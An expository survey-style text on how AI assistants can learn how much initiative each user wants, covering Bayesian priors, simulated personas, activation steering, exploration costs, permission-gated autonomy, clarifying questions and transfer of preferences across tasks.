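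An assistant can use a question to work out which group a new user belongs to. Suppose 70% of users are delegators, who accept 90% of actions, and 30% are reviewers, who accept 20%. Before it knows anything else, the assistant should expect Ruth to accept 69%. It then asks whether it may send routine replies without checking with her, a question to which 80% of delegators and 10% of reviewers would say yes. She says no. The probability that she is a reviewer is now

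(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66,

and her expected acceptance rate drops to 0.44. If the assistant had acted instead and she had refused, the estimate would have dropped somewhat further, to 0.36, but at the cost of an unwanted action. An assistant can use the choices of similar users in the same way to predict which permissions a person will grant.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE on this principle. It uses complete profiles of other users to learn which preferences go together. It then asks a new user the question whose answer would reveal the most about their other preferences. In one example, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if the user rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if the user likes one.

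The researchers scored answers on a scale where 0 was an answer written without knowing the user's preferences and 100 was one written with full knowledge of them. After five questions, CAPE scored between 77 and 87, depending on the subject. Answers written for the average user, with no questions asked, scored between 72 and 82. Five well-chosen questions therefore added only four to six points to a good default. Badly chosen questions can make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic one.

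All of these users were simulated, and their preferences were about the style of answers. Real people may also be poor at saying in advance how much initiative they want. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes the usual opening questionnaires as tedious and often poor at predicting what people later do. It instead proposes a short written persona, based on a person's earlier decisions, that they could take from one assistant to another without sharing the raw history. The persona would need updating as the person changed.

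When an assistant has no record to learn from, a language model can guess a new user's preferences. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gives a model one sentence about a new user and no past choices, and asks it to estimate that person's preferences numerically. The model can do this for anyone, including people unlike any existing user, but its estimates depend on what it associates with the sentence.

The simplest option is a cautious default, and the most cautious useful one on the five-level scale is *suggest*, because an assistant that starts at *silent* gets almost no reactions to learn from. An unwanted suggestion is a small nuisance, and Ruth's response to it helps the assistant judge whether she would have wanted the action. But with this default, Tom has to approve things he would happily have left to the assistant. The assistant could ask him early on whether he wants it to do more, though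 each question is also an interruption.

### Training on a thousand invented people

A company launching its first assistant has no existing users on whom to base its starting assumptions about new ones. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* describes using simulated users instead. The researchers took 1,000 personas from a public collection based on US census statistics, and the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each, from morning showers to client presentations. At points in the week, an assistant proposed help. GPT-4.1, playing the persona, judged whether the help was appropriate, gave reasons and wrote the message the persona would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

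The researchers sorted the preferences into five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | When the assistant may step in | Announce deliveries only after 6 pm on weekdays |
| Domain priorities | Which goals matter most | Put saving energy before convenience |
| Autonomy | How much control the user keeps | Ask before any purchase over $50 |
| Communication style | Tone and detail | Keep it brief and skip explanations |
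| Context | How behaviour should vary by place | Use different lighting in the bedroom and living room |

Autonomy corresponds most closely to the initiative level, and scheduling to interruptibility.

In the first stage, the researchers trained a small model, with three billion parameters, to identify which categories mattered in each example and write a suitable message. This single model for everyone is small enough to run on a phone and serves as the population prior. Its guess is stored in its weights rather than in a pair of numbers.

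The second stage adapts the model to one person through activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds something to these numbers as the model works. For each category k, the assistant keeps a direction

v_k = (average activation for what the user asked for) − (average activation for what the user rejected)

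and a strength α_k. When it writes a new message, it changes the activation h at the chosen layers to

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + α₄v₄ + α₅v₅.

Suppose Ruth rejects the message "I have moved your dentist's appointment" and writes "Ask me before you move anything". If activations had only two numbers, the rejected message might give (0.6, 0.1) and her comment (0.2, 0.9). Subtracting the first from the second gives the autonomy direction, (−0.4, 0.8). With a strength of 0.5, the assistant adds half of this direction to a later activation, so (0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.7). Further complaints about autonomy raise the strength up to a fixed limit. If no recent feedback supports the preference, the strength decays and the assistant gradually returns to the behaviour it learned from the population.

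The assistant adjusts its steering only when the user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or rates some aspect of it below 3 out of 5. It therefore learns nothing from an accepted suggestion, and it treats an ignored one as a complaint even if the user never saw it. The steering direction may also capture more than the preference. In the example, one text is a user's comment and the other is an assistant's message, so their difference partly reflects how users and assistants write. According to *FleetPilot* (2026), which also uses steering for personalization, such a contrast may not isolate the preference, and a stronger push may not produce a steadily larger change in behaviour.

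### Results in simulation and with 34 people

The researchers tested the assistant on the 1,000 personas, with 100 opportunities to step in for each. The timing score is the share of moments when the assistant spoke or stayed silent as the persona wished. The quality score is the persona's average rating, from 0 to 1, of the messages it received.

| Version of the assistant | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
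| Untrained | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Trained only to write messages | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Trained on the five categories | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Five categories, then steering | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Five categories, then retraining for each user | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Most of the gain came from the population stage, and steering added little, if anything. For activities left out of the training data, steering raised the timing score by 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.20, and the quality ratings didn't change.

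The timing scores also need careful interpretation. The untrained model's score of 0.14 is far worse than a coin toss. If it failed by speaking at nearly every moment, an assistant that never spoke would have scored about 0.86, as high as the trained ones.

The gains also depended on which model played the user. The assistant's timing score was 0.88 with GPT-4.1, which had written the training data, but 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 with Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant had apparently learned a good deal about how GPT-4.1 portrays users. Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 improved timing and quality, but going from 100 to 1,000 slightly lowered both, probably because the additional personas repeated much the same preferences.

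The researchers then ran a study with 34 people, 29 of them under 35. Each participant saw ten storyboards of everyday scenes and, for each scene, chose the more appropriate of two possible assistant messages. They preferred the trained assistant's message 62% of the time. The assistant had tailored those messages to invented personas, not to the participants. The result therefore suggests that training made its messages more appropriate in general, but it can't show that the assistant suited each person.

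The second part of the study tested adaptation. The same people went through ten more scenes with an assistant that stayed fixed, one that was steered after each round of feedback, or one that alternated between the two. The steered assistant got higher average ratings than the fixed one for trust, comfort, satisfaction and two measures of how far it had adapted. The alternating one mostly fell in between. Each group had only about 11 people, so the researchers treat these results as descriptive. The participants also rated five aspects of every message and could explain what they wanted instead, which is far more feedback than an assistant in everyday use would get.

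### Invented people and real ones

To supply a good prior, an invented population needs members who differ from one another as real people do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by making language-model copies of real people, each based on that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their copies the same new questions, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The copies' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the outcomes, and the average correlation between a person's answers and their copy's was only 0.20.

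If simulated users vary less than real ones, an assistant that sets its prior from them will make the prior too strong. Suppose real users' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 0.28, but the simulated users' rates have one of 0.12. The assistant will then choose a prior strength of 10 instead of 1. After a new user has accepted 3 of 10 suggestions, it will estimate their acceptance rate at 0.55 instead of 0.35, and may keep bothering them.

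The average may be wrong as well. Peng and colleagues found that the copies were more comfortable with technology than the people were, for instance more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by online targeting. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, pushed back less often when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. An assistant that learned from them would probably see too few refusals and start out too bold.

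Five people checked whether the preferences invented for the 1,000 personas were plausible, giving 1,000 ratings across 600 examples. They judged 67.4% usable, 24.9% borderline and 7.7% unusable, and gave the lowest marks for diversity, at 3.2 out of 5. But plausibility is a weak test of realism. One criterion was whether a preference followed naturally from the persona's background, so a retired accountant who wants an assistant to act without asking might lose marks for being surprising, even though real people often have surprising preferences. The researchers say the personas may contain stereotyped links between demographics and behaviour.

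Giving the model more facts about a person doesn't easily fix this. In Peng and colleagues' study, copies with all 500 answers had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for copies with only 14 demographic facts. The full answers raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20, so they helped to rank people but barely brought the predictions closer to what each person said. The copies were also less accurate for people with lower incomes or less education. Similarly, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users were the worst stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English. If an assistant's starting guess has the same bias, these users will get more unwanted help in their first week and be more likely to switch the assistant off.

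Simulated users can still be useful for teaching a model how to learn about people, if real users supply the facts. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to predict a user's choice from a few of their other choices, using only simulated users. The model was then given some real choices from each of 50 people and answered further questions for them. The participants preferred its answers to the untrained model's 68% of the time. The questions were general, such as how to learn to cook, so the result may not carry over to initiative.

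Singh and colleagues attribute much of their success to how they built the population. They had the model answer each question from several viewpoints, which gave more variety than sampling more answers. When a persona's description was too vague to settle a choice, they picked an answer at random and added it to the description so that the persona's later choices would be consistent. They also discarded data in which users disagreed too much, because the model can only learn from data with some shared patterns. This could remove the most unusual users and so reduce the variety gained from the other steps.

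An assistant can also leave demographics out. One version of *Agentic-Priors* replaces the user's profile with a generic line, and the walking app pooled its users by how they responded, without using demographics. Bose and colleagues recommend telling people when an answer rests on an inference about them and letting them correct the inference.

A poor prior matters less if it is weak, because a few dozen reactions from the user will outweigh it. But reactions can correct a prior only if it makes the assistant take too much initiative. If a stereotype leads the assistant to assume that an older user wants no help, it will offer none, and she will have nothing to accept or refuse.

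## The cost of testing what a user will tolerate

An assistant can break that silence by making an offer it has little reason to expect the user to accept. Researchers call this exploration, which means trying a behaviour partly to learn how the user reacts. Online shops explore constantly, for instance by showing a new page layout to some visitors, and a bad layout loses them a few sales. But an assistant has to experiment on the person it serves. If it moves one of Ruth's meetings to find out whether she minds, she bears the inconvenience, and she may switch the assistant off before it can use what it learned.

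Suppose an assistant chooses each week between suggesting and acting. Suggesting is worth 0.7 a week to every user. Acting is worth 1 a week to the 60% of users who welcome it, but the other 40% switch the assistant off the first time it acts, after which it is worth nothing to them. The assistant has no information about which group its user is in.

Acting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 a week on average. That is less than 0.7, so a cautious assistant suggests every week. It never learns that most of its users would rather it acted, because both kinds of user respond to suggestions in the same way. If it asks once, "Shall I just do this from now on?", it can act for those who say yes and keep suggesting to those who say no. That is worth

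0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

a week, less the cost of the question. The gain over always suggesting is 0.18 a week, and the user pays for the question only once. If the question is as much of a nuisance as a week without suggestions, it pays for itself within four weeks. Someone who will use the assistant for only a fortnight is better off without it.

Real users are probably more forgiving. Suppose only a share s of those who dislike the action switch the assistant off, and the rest tolerate one wasted week before it goes back to suggesting. In the long run, acting once as a trial is then worth about 0.6 + 0.28 × (1 − s) a week, which beats 0.7 if s is below 0.64. Asking is usually still better. If s is 5% and the user would otherwise stay for 100 weeks, the trial is worth about 1.7 less than a question that doesn't bother the user, so the assistant should ask unless the question bothers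 people more than losing two weeks of suggestions would.

### When the user's only reaction is to leave

Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, worked out what a platform should do if dissatisfied users leave for good. They had newsletters and phone notifications in mind, but the model also fits an assistant's initiative. Each user has a hidden tolerance, θ, and the platform knows only how θ varies across the population. In each period the platform chooses an intensity x, such as the number of emails to send. If x is no higher than θ, the platform earns a reward r(x), which normally rises with x. If x is higher, the user leaves and the platform earns nothing more. The platform discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period.

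The natural plan is to start low and raise x for as long as the user stays. Johari and Schmit prove that this is a mistake. The best plan is to find the x that maximises

r(x) × (share of users whose tolerance is at least x)

and use it from the first day to the last.

To see why, take a plan that uses a low intensity y today and a higher one, z, tomorrow. Users whose tolerance is below y leave today whether the platform chooses y or z. For everyone else, the plan implies that moving to z tomorrow is better than another safe day at y. But then moving to z today would have been better too, because the platform learns nothing from the day at y that changes the decision.

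Suppose tolerances range evenly from 0 to 1, r(x) = x and γ = 0.9. The best constant intensity is 0.5, which drives away half the users at once and earns 2.5 per user on average. Starting at 0.25 and moving to 0.5 in the second period earns 2.44, and staying at 0.25 forever earns 1.88. In the switch-off example, acting earns 1 from 60% of users and suggesting earns 0.7 from all of them, so there too the assistant should keep to one choice, suggesting, and never experiment.

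Under these assumptions, an assistant gains nothing by climbing gradually from *suggest* to *ask first* to *act and report*. But the assumptions are strict. They treat each user's tolerance as fixed, whereas Ruth may happily let an assistant do in June what she would have hated in January, once it has a good record. The advice to start a new user with a high threshold and lower it later depends on tolerance growing in this way. The model also maximizes the platform's rewards, not the users'. In the numerical example, the best policy for the platform loses half the users on the first day, even though that is a bad result for the users who leave.

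If tolerance varies from day to day instead, a constant intensity is still best, but it should be lower. With the same numbers and a new tolerance every period, the best intensity falls from 0.5 to about 0.24, because each period brings a new risk of losing the user. When users have a stable tolerance with some daily variation around it, the best plan raises the intensity over time and is generally too complex to compute. Constant plans do nearly as well if the variation is very small or very large. When it is large, the assistant learns little from each reaction, and users don't stay long enough for it to benefit from what it learns.

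Trials become worthwhile when users complain before they leave. In a second version of the model, a user who has been pushed too far stays with some probability, and the platform learns that it overstepped. The best plan then resembles a binary search, in which the platform raises the intensity if the user doesn't complain and lowers it after a complaint. The search stops early, so a user with a tolerance of 0.9 gets a few increases and then a constant intensity well below 0.9, because another increase would risk more than it could gain. This happens even if nobody ever leaves, since each overstep still wastes a period. Compared with the version without feedback, the platform should start at a higher intensity if annoyed users seldom leave, and at a lower one if they often leave and it puts weight on the distant future.

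A visible "don't do this again" button collects data, and if it also leads some users to complain instead of leaving, the assistant loses fewer users when it experiments. The timing of a trial matters too. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) models a user whose chance of leaving depends on recent experience as well as the current item. Its two algorithms explore more when the user liked the previous recommendation and less when they didn't, and in simulations they did much better than standard methods. The assistant should therefore avoid testing something new on Ruth the day after a botched meeting change.

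### Exploring only with permission

Unlike Johari and Schmit's platform, which never asks its users anything, a competence-aware system has to get a person's permission before it tries a new level of autonomy. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced the idea for robots and self-driving cars, and Basich, Svegliato and colleagues set out the full theory in *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022).

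Their main example is a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck. It can wait, edge out for a better view, or overtake through the oncoming lane. For each of these it also chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the driver does | Reactions the car can get | Closest initiative level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drives | None | Silent |
| Verified | Approves the manoeuvre beforehand | Approval or disapproval | Ask first |
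| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or nothing | Act and report |
| Unsupervised | Need not watch | Override or nothing | Act without reporting |

The system uses the driver's reactions to estimate how likely each response is for every combination of situation, action and level. It then picks the level with the lowest expected cost, including the burden on the driver of helping. The researchers define the system's competence as the level it would pick if it knew the driver's true reactions. This unusual definition describes the car and driver together, so a car that overtakes flawlessly has low competence if its driver always grabs the wheel.

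For Ruth's assistant, this is the same choice between asking and acting as before, except that it now depends on the chance that she undoes a change. To estimate that chance, the assistant needs to know how she reacts to a level it may never have used. Basich and colleagues solve this with a method called gated exploration. The system keeps a list of permitted levels for each action in each situation. When it explores, it either uses a level on the list or asks the person about one next to a listed level, which it adds only if they agree. In the paper's example, a car that may overtake only under supervision learns that its driver almost never intervenes in daylight with clear visibility and little traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

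A system that starts within the limits its user accepts will stay within them, because every later addition has the user's consent. The researchers call this level-safety. It means only that the car does nothing its driver has forbidden, so the car could still crash.

They also prove that the system eventually settles on the best level everywhere, under these conditions:

- Every situation keeps coming up, so that reactions to it accumulate.
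- The person reacts fairly consistently, and their standards don't change.
- The person would permit the best level and every step on the way to it.
- The system stops exploring only when another reaction would be worth almost nothing, and then uses the cheapest permitted level.

These conditions would often fail for an office assistant. Cancelling a client meeting may come up only twice a year, and people's standards change. The third condition fails for Tom, who hates questions. He would refuse to let his assistant move from *suggest* to *ask first*, but he would be happy for it to act and report. Because the assistant can move only one step at a time, it never reaches that level. It ought to be able to propose skipping a level. The proof also covers only the long run and gives no limit on how many reactions the assistant needs.

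Gated exploration as defined only adds permissions. The system can choose a lower level of initiative if that becomes preferable, but the higher one stays permitted. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework in which an agent gains autonomy in a skill only with evidence that it performs well and a person's recorded authorisation, but loses it automatically when quality drops. A busy user therefore doesn't have to notice the problem first.

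The researchers tested their systems mostly in simulation, but they also analysed when two safety drivers overrode a prototype car. One feature of the driving situation correlated at 0.11 with a certain kind of override for the first driver and at −0.24 for the second. This difference supports learning each person's limits separately, though the evidence is weak with only two drivers. The analysis also raised a problem for the condition of consistency. No feature had a correlation stronger than 0.4 with any kind of override by the first driver, and the strongest for the second was 0.55, so the drivers were probably reacting to things the car's model left out.

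### What the assistant hasn't learned and what varies

When a person reacts differently to what seems to be the same action, the assistant may be missing a relevant detail, or the person may be inconsistent. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) assumes the assistant is missing something. In one example, a delivery robot gets permission to open closed doors half the time, seemingly at random. Once it takes door size into account, it finds that the person always approves for light doors and never for heavy ones. The paper's system flags situations in which it can't predict any reaction with enough confidence, then searches sensor data it hasn't been using for a feature that separates approvals from refusals. It reuses past reactions, so it doesn't have to ask the person anything more. In simulated deliveries, it operated at a lower cost than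 a version that couldn't add features.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* that an assistant unsure of a user's preference should ask if the uncertainty is reducible and stop asking if it is irreducible. Uncertainty is reducible (epistemic) when it comes from having too little data about this person in this situation, and irreducible (aleatoric) when the person's preference really varies.

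Suppose Tom has accepted 60 of the 100 drafts an assistant has sent him. Ruth is new, so the assistant estimates her acceptance rate from a population prior, which is also 0.6 and counts as much as five observed reactions. The assistant should send a draft only if the user's acceptance rate is above 0.55. One more acceptance or refusal from Tom would move his estimate to 0.604 or 0.594, both above the threshold, so his answer can't change what the assistant does. One from Ruth would move hers to 0.67 or 0.50, and a refusal would change the decision. The assistant therefore can't tell from an estimate of 0.6 alone whether a question is worth asking. *Proactive Service Agents* states the general rule that a question has no information value if no answer to it would change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options.

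In a paper that reports no experiment, An and colleagues also propose that an assistant's question should depend on what it doesn't know about the user. If a home assistant is relying on what other people like, it should ask about a habit, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches the desk. If it knows the habit but not the circumstances, it should ask whether the user is working on the screen right now. If the user's preference simply varies, it can take the option that is easiest to reverse, rotate among acceptable ones, or ask only when the stakes are high.

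There is some evidence that people want assistants to work this way. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had annotators choose among replies to 500 conversations in five languages. When a preference was clear, 90% of choices went to the reply that simply acted on it. When later remarks had put the preference in doubt, that share fell to 8.5%, and most choices went to replies that asked, checked or offered alternatives. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they didn't have to put up with the questions themselves.

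Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, still acted on the old preference in 59% of replies when it was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. When the preference was uncertain, they picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of cases. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that an assistant needs an explicit step for deciding whether to ask. PAHF has a crude version of this step, since it asks when its notes contain nothing relevant.

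The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart. An and colleagues propose that the assistant conclude that a preference varies if the ambiguity persists after many observations. Basich and colleagues treat the same pattern as a sign that a feature is missing. If Ruth accepts 60% of drafts, she may be changeable, or she may accept every draft to a colleague and none to a client. In the second case, an assistant that concludes she is changeable will keep drafting mail to her clients. A sensible order is to search the existing records first, since that requires nothing of Ruth, then ask her once what makes the difference, and only then accept that her preference varies.

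Some uncertainty isn't about the user at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information was about the world, such as a booking's status or a rule on refunds, and only 10.9% was about the user. Their system generates several interpretations of what the user wants and predicts the next action under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it asks the user. If it is unsure of the action even under a single interpretation, it looks for the facts with its tools. With a small language model as the agent, this raised the success rate by 4.6 points to 28.2%, and it took about two fewer steps per task. Ruth's assistant can likewise check whether Friday is free without asking her. (The paper calls ambiguity about the user's goal aleatoric, although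 a question can resolve it. An and colleagues use the word for what no question can resolve.)

### Undoing an action or asking beforehand

If a user can easily undo an action, the assistant can find out whether they want it by doing it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Ruth doesn't want a newsletter filed, and that she loses 0.5 if she has to move it back and 0.3 if she has to answer a question. Filing it has an expected loss of 0.2, so the assistant should file it without asking. If the action is to cancel a client meeting, and a mistake is equally likely but would lose her 20, the expected loss is 8, which is more than she would lose by answering almost any question.

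*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that makes this comparison for each reply. A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the answers to its best question and scores the action it would take after each. It asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the expected score for acting now. In household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking first was no better than answering and being corrected.

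All of its users were simulated, and they noticed and corrected errors more reliably than people would. Undoing a change also works only if the user notices it in time. An email is reversible for a few seconds at most, and a new date is hard to undo once a colleague has booked a train for it. The assistant should therefore count an action as reversible only if the user is likely to notice it while it can still be undone.

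An assistant can't resolve every uncertainty by asking, because questions take up the user's attention too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person supervising several agents. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so at some point the agent should ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first.

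The model also shows that no agent can decide which question deserves attention from its own task alone, because each question delays all the others. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced average cost by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for deciding when to ask. Questions asked to learn a preference are seldom urgent, so an assistant can hold them until the person is free and nothing else is waiting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examines the same trade-off within a single long task, where asking makes the agent surer before it acts but causes interruption and delay.

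Asking users questions can also make them check an assistant's recommendations less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, while the other group spent 81. They accepted 60% of all recommendations unchanged and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 46% and 39% in the other group.

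Some of that extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just given, while the other group got random options. But people who had answered questions were also less likely to point out mistakes in the parts of the decision they had been asked about (23% of the time, compared with 37% for other mistakes). An assistant that asks Ruth how she likes her meetings scheduled, and then counts her next few acceptances as proof that it understood, will overestimate how well it knows her preferences.

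### Agreeing to be experimented on

Gated exploration comes closest to asking for consent, since the person agrees to each new level before the system tries it. But Basich and colleagues assume a single human authority. The driver can permit the car to overtake unsupervised, but the people in the oncoming lane have no say. When Ruth lets her assistant try moving meetings without asking, the trial also affects her colleagues. That is a reason to start with actions that affect only her, such as filing mail, even if she would allow more.

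Consent is harder to claim when a trial on one user benefits others. Johari and Schmit also considered a platform that doesn't yet know how tolerant its users are. In a simulation with 2,000 users, the best-performing method learned the exact tolerance of the first 110, in effect by raising the intensity until each of them left, and then gave everyone else the best constant level. It also had the advantage of knowing the rewards in advance. The approach was efficient for the platform, but the first 110 users gained nothing from an experiment designed to find out what would make them quit.

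Ruth can reasonably agree to a trial that teaches her own assistant about her. An and colleagues suggest letting users set an "asking budget", postpone questions, and mark situations in which the assistant must not interrupt. The same settings could limit the number of trials each week and list things the assistant may never try. The assistant could then ask a single question, such as "May I sometimes try filing your newsletters, and show you each time?", to get permission for dozens of small experiments. Showing her each one would still interrupt her, though, and she may be more patient with something she knows is a test than she would be on an ordinary day.

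## Whether a learned level carries over to other tasks

Tom dislikes needless questions, and for three months he has let his assistant file his email without asking. Now he wants it to handle his bills too, but it has no record of how he reacts to payments. It could apply what it learned from his email, which researchers call transfer. If it started from nothing instead, it would need weeks of his reactions for every new kind of task.

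How much a learned level should carry over to other tasks depends on how one person's preferences for different tasks are related. On a scale of initiative from 1 (*silent*) to 5 (*act without reporting*), the average user might prefer 4 for filing email and 3 (*ask first*) for payments, while Tom prefers 5 for filing.

If each person has one general disposition, Tom delegates boldly everywhere, and the assistant should pay his bills without telling him. If people have separate preferences in each domain, his email habits don't predict what he wants for payments, and the assistant should ask before paying, as it would with a stranger. Or each person may have a personal average with an offset for each domain. Tom is then bolder than most people in general, but everyone is more careful with payments. The assistant starts from the average level for payments, 3, and adds part of the one level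 by which Tom exceeds the average on filing. If it adds a third, its guess is 3.3, so it still asks first, but it should expect him to want more initiative sooner than other users do.

### Higher stakes raise the threshold

The right level of initiative can differ between tasks even if Tom's attitude doesn't, because the intervention threshold c / (c + g) depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a correctly filed message saves him ten seconds and a misfiled one loses him ten. His threshold for filing is 0.5. Paying a bill correctly saves him two minutes, but paying a fake invoice means an hour on the phone to his bank, so his threshold for payments is 60/62, or 0.97. If the assistant used the filing threshold for payments, it would pay bills it was only 90% sure were genuine, and each of those payments would lose him 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 2 = 4.2 minutes on average.

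Mistakes bother Ruth three times as much as they bother Tom, so her thresholds are 0.75 for filing and 180/182, or 0.99, for payments. The ratio c / g is a personal factor k (1 for Tom, 3 for Ruth) multiplied by a task factor r (1 for filing, 30 for payments). Taking logarithms gives

log(c / g) = log k + log r,

which is a personal average plus an offset for the task. An assistant could therefore learn k from someone's email and carry it over to payments, as long as it gets r from somewhere else, such as other users or the designer's estimate of the damage. It also needs a new estimate of p, since filing hundreds of messages correctly doesn't prove that it can spot a fake invoice.

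All this assumes that k really is the same for every task. Tom may be careless about his mail and anxious about money.

### Are cautious people cautious about everything?

Psychologists have studied whether a person's willingness to take risks carries over from one area of life to another. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked 560 students how likely they were to do 101 risky things, from co-signing a friend's car loan to bungee jumping, and how risky each one seemed. The questions covered money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. People who took risks in one area were only somewhat more likely to take them in another, with an average correlation of 0.44 between the scores for the five areas. Even the money questions split into gambling and investing in the analysis.

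Weber and colleagues explain such differences with a formula much like the threshold rule, in which a person's liking for a risky option is

a × (expected benefit) + b × (perceived risk) + a constant.

They found that people behaved differently across domains mainly because they saw different risks and benefits in each one. Their attitude to the risk they perceived, b, explained less of the difference. If delegation works the same way, k may carry over fairly well, but r is partly personal. The assistant would have to learn how dangerous Tom thinks a payment is, and it can't learn that from his email.

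The low correlations also overstate how much people vary from one domain to another. When 121 of the students repeated the questionnaire a month later, their new financial scores correlated at only 0.44 with their old ones, so no measure from another domain could have predicted them well. *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes* reports a fairer comparison, in which people made choices about monetary and medical risks on two occasions. Their attitudes to risk were only partly consistent, both between domains (correlations of 0.24 and 0.37) and over time (0.51 for money and 0.39 for medicine).

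Other researchers find a general tendency alongside the specific ones. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* analyses 39 measures of risk taking. One general factor captured 61% of the explained variance, and seven narrower factors, such as health, traffic and financial risk, captured the rest. *Beyond money* reports that a model of Weber and colleagues' scale fitted the answers much better once it included a general component, though it still didn't fit them well. Both results support a personal average with offsets. However, they concern risks that people take themselves, and someone who loves skydiving may still want to approve every payment an assistant makes.

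### One person's wishes for several tasks

There is less evidence about initiative itself. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gives the example of a user who would delegate scheduling but not sending email and notes that researchers haven't systematically studied how people vary delegation within a single system.

The amount of automation workers want varies by task. In the largest survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs. On average, workers welcomed automation for 46.1% of the tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Because the researchers averaged the ratings for each task, these figures can't show whether a worker who would hand over one task would also hand over another.

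In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked the same 289 people how much of a task AI should do in nine areas of life, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Averages included 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance and 1.51 for mental health. In finance, 17.0% of answers wanted the AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing, so the average is a poor guide to what Tom wants done about his bills. Many people also distinguished between doing the work and making the decision. One wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants never had to answer the approval requests they asked for.

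Two studies of software developers come closest to measuring how much a person's preference carries over. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, had 203 developers rate how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They then divided the variation in the ratings into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
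|---|---|
| Some developers give more autonomy than others overall | 27.6% |
| Some activities get more autonomy than others overall | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 70.3% |

These shares imply how much weight an assistant should give a rating of one activity when predicting another. If a developer rates one activity a point above average, the best guess for another activity is 27.6 / (27.6 + 70.3), or 0.28, of a point above average. With ratings for n activities, the best guess is n / (n + 2.5) of their average deviation, which is 0.66 after five ratings. Even knowing a developer's personal average exactly would leave 70.3% of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation is real, as when a developer delegates testing freely but watches security work closely. Some is noise, and the study can't separate the two because it has only one rating per developer for each activity.

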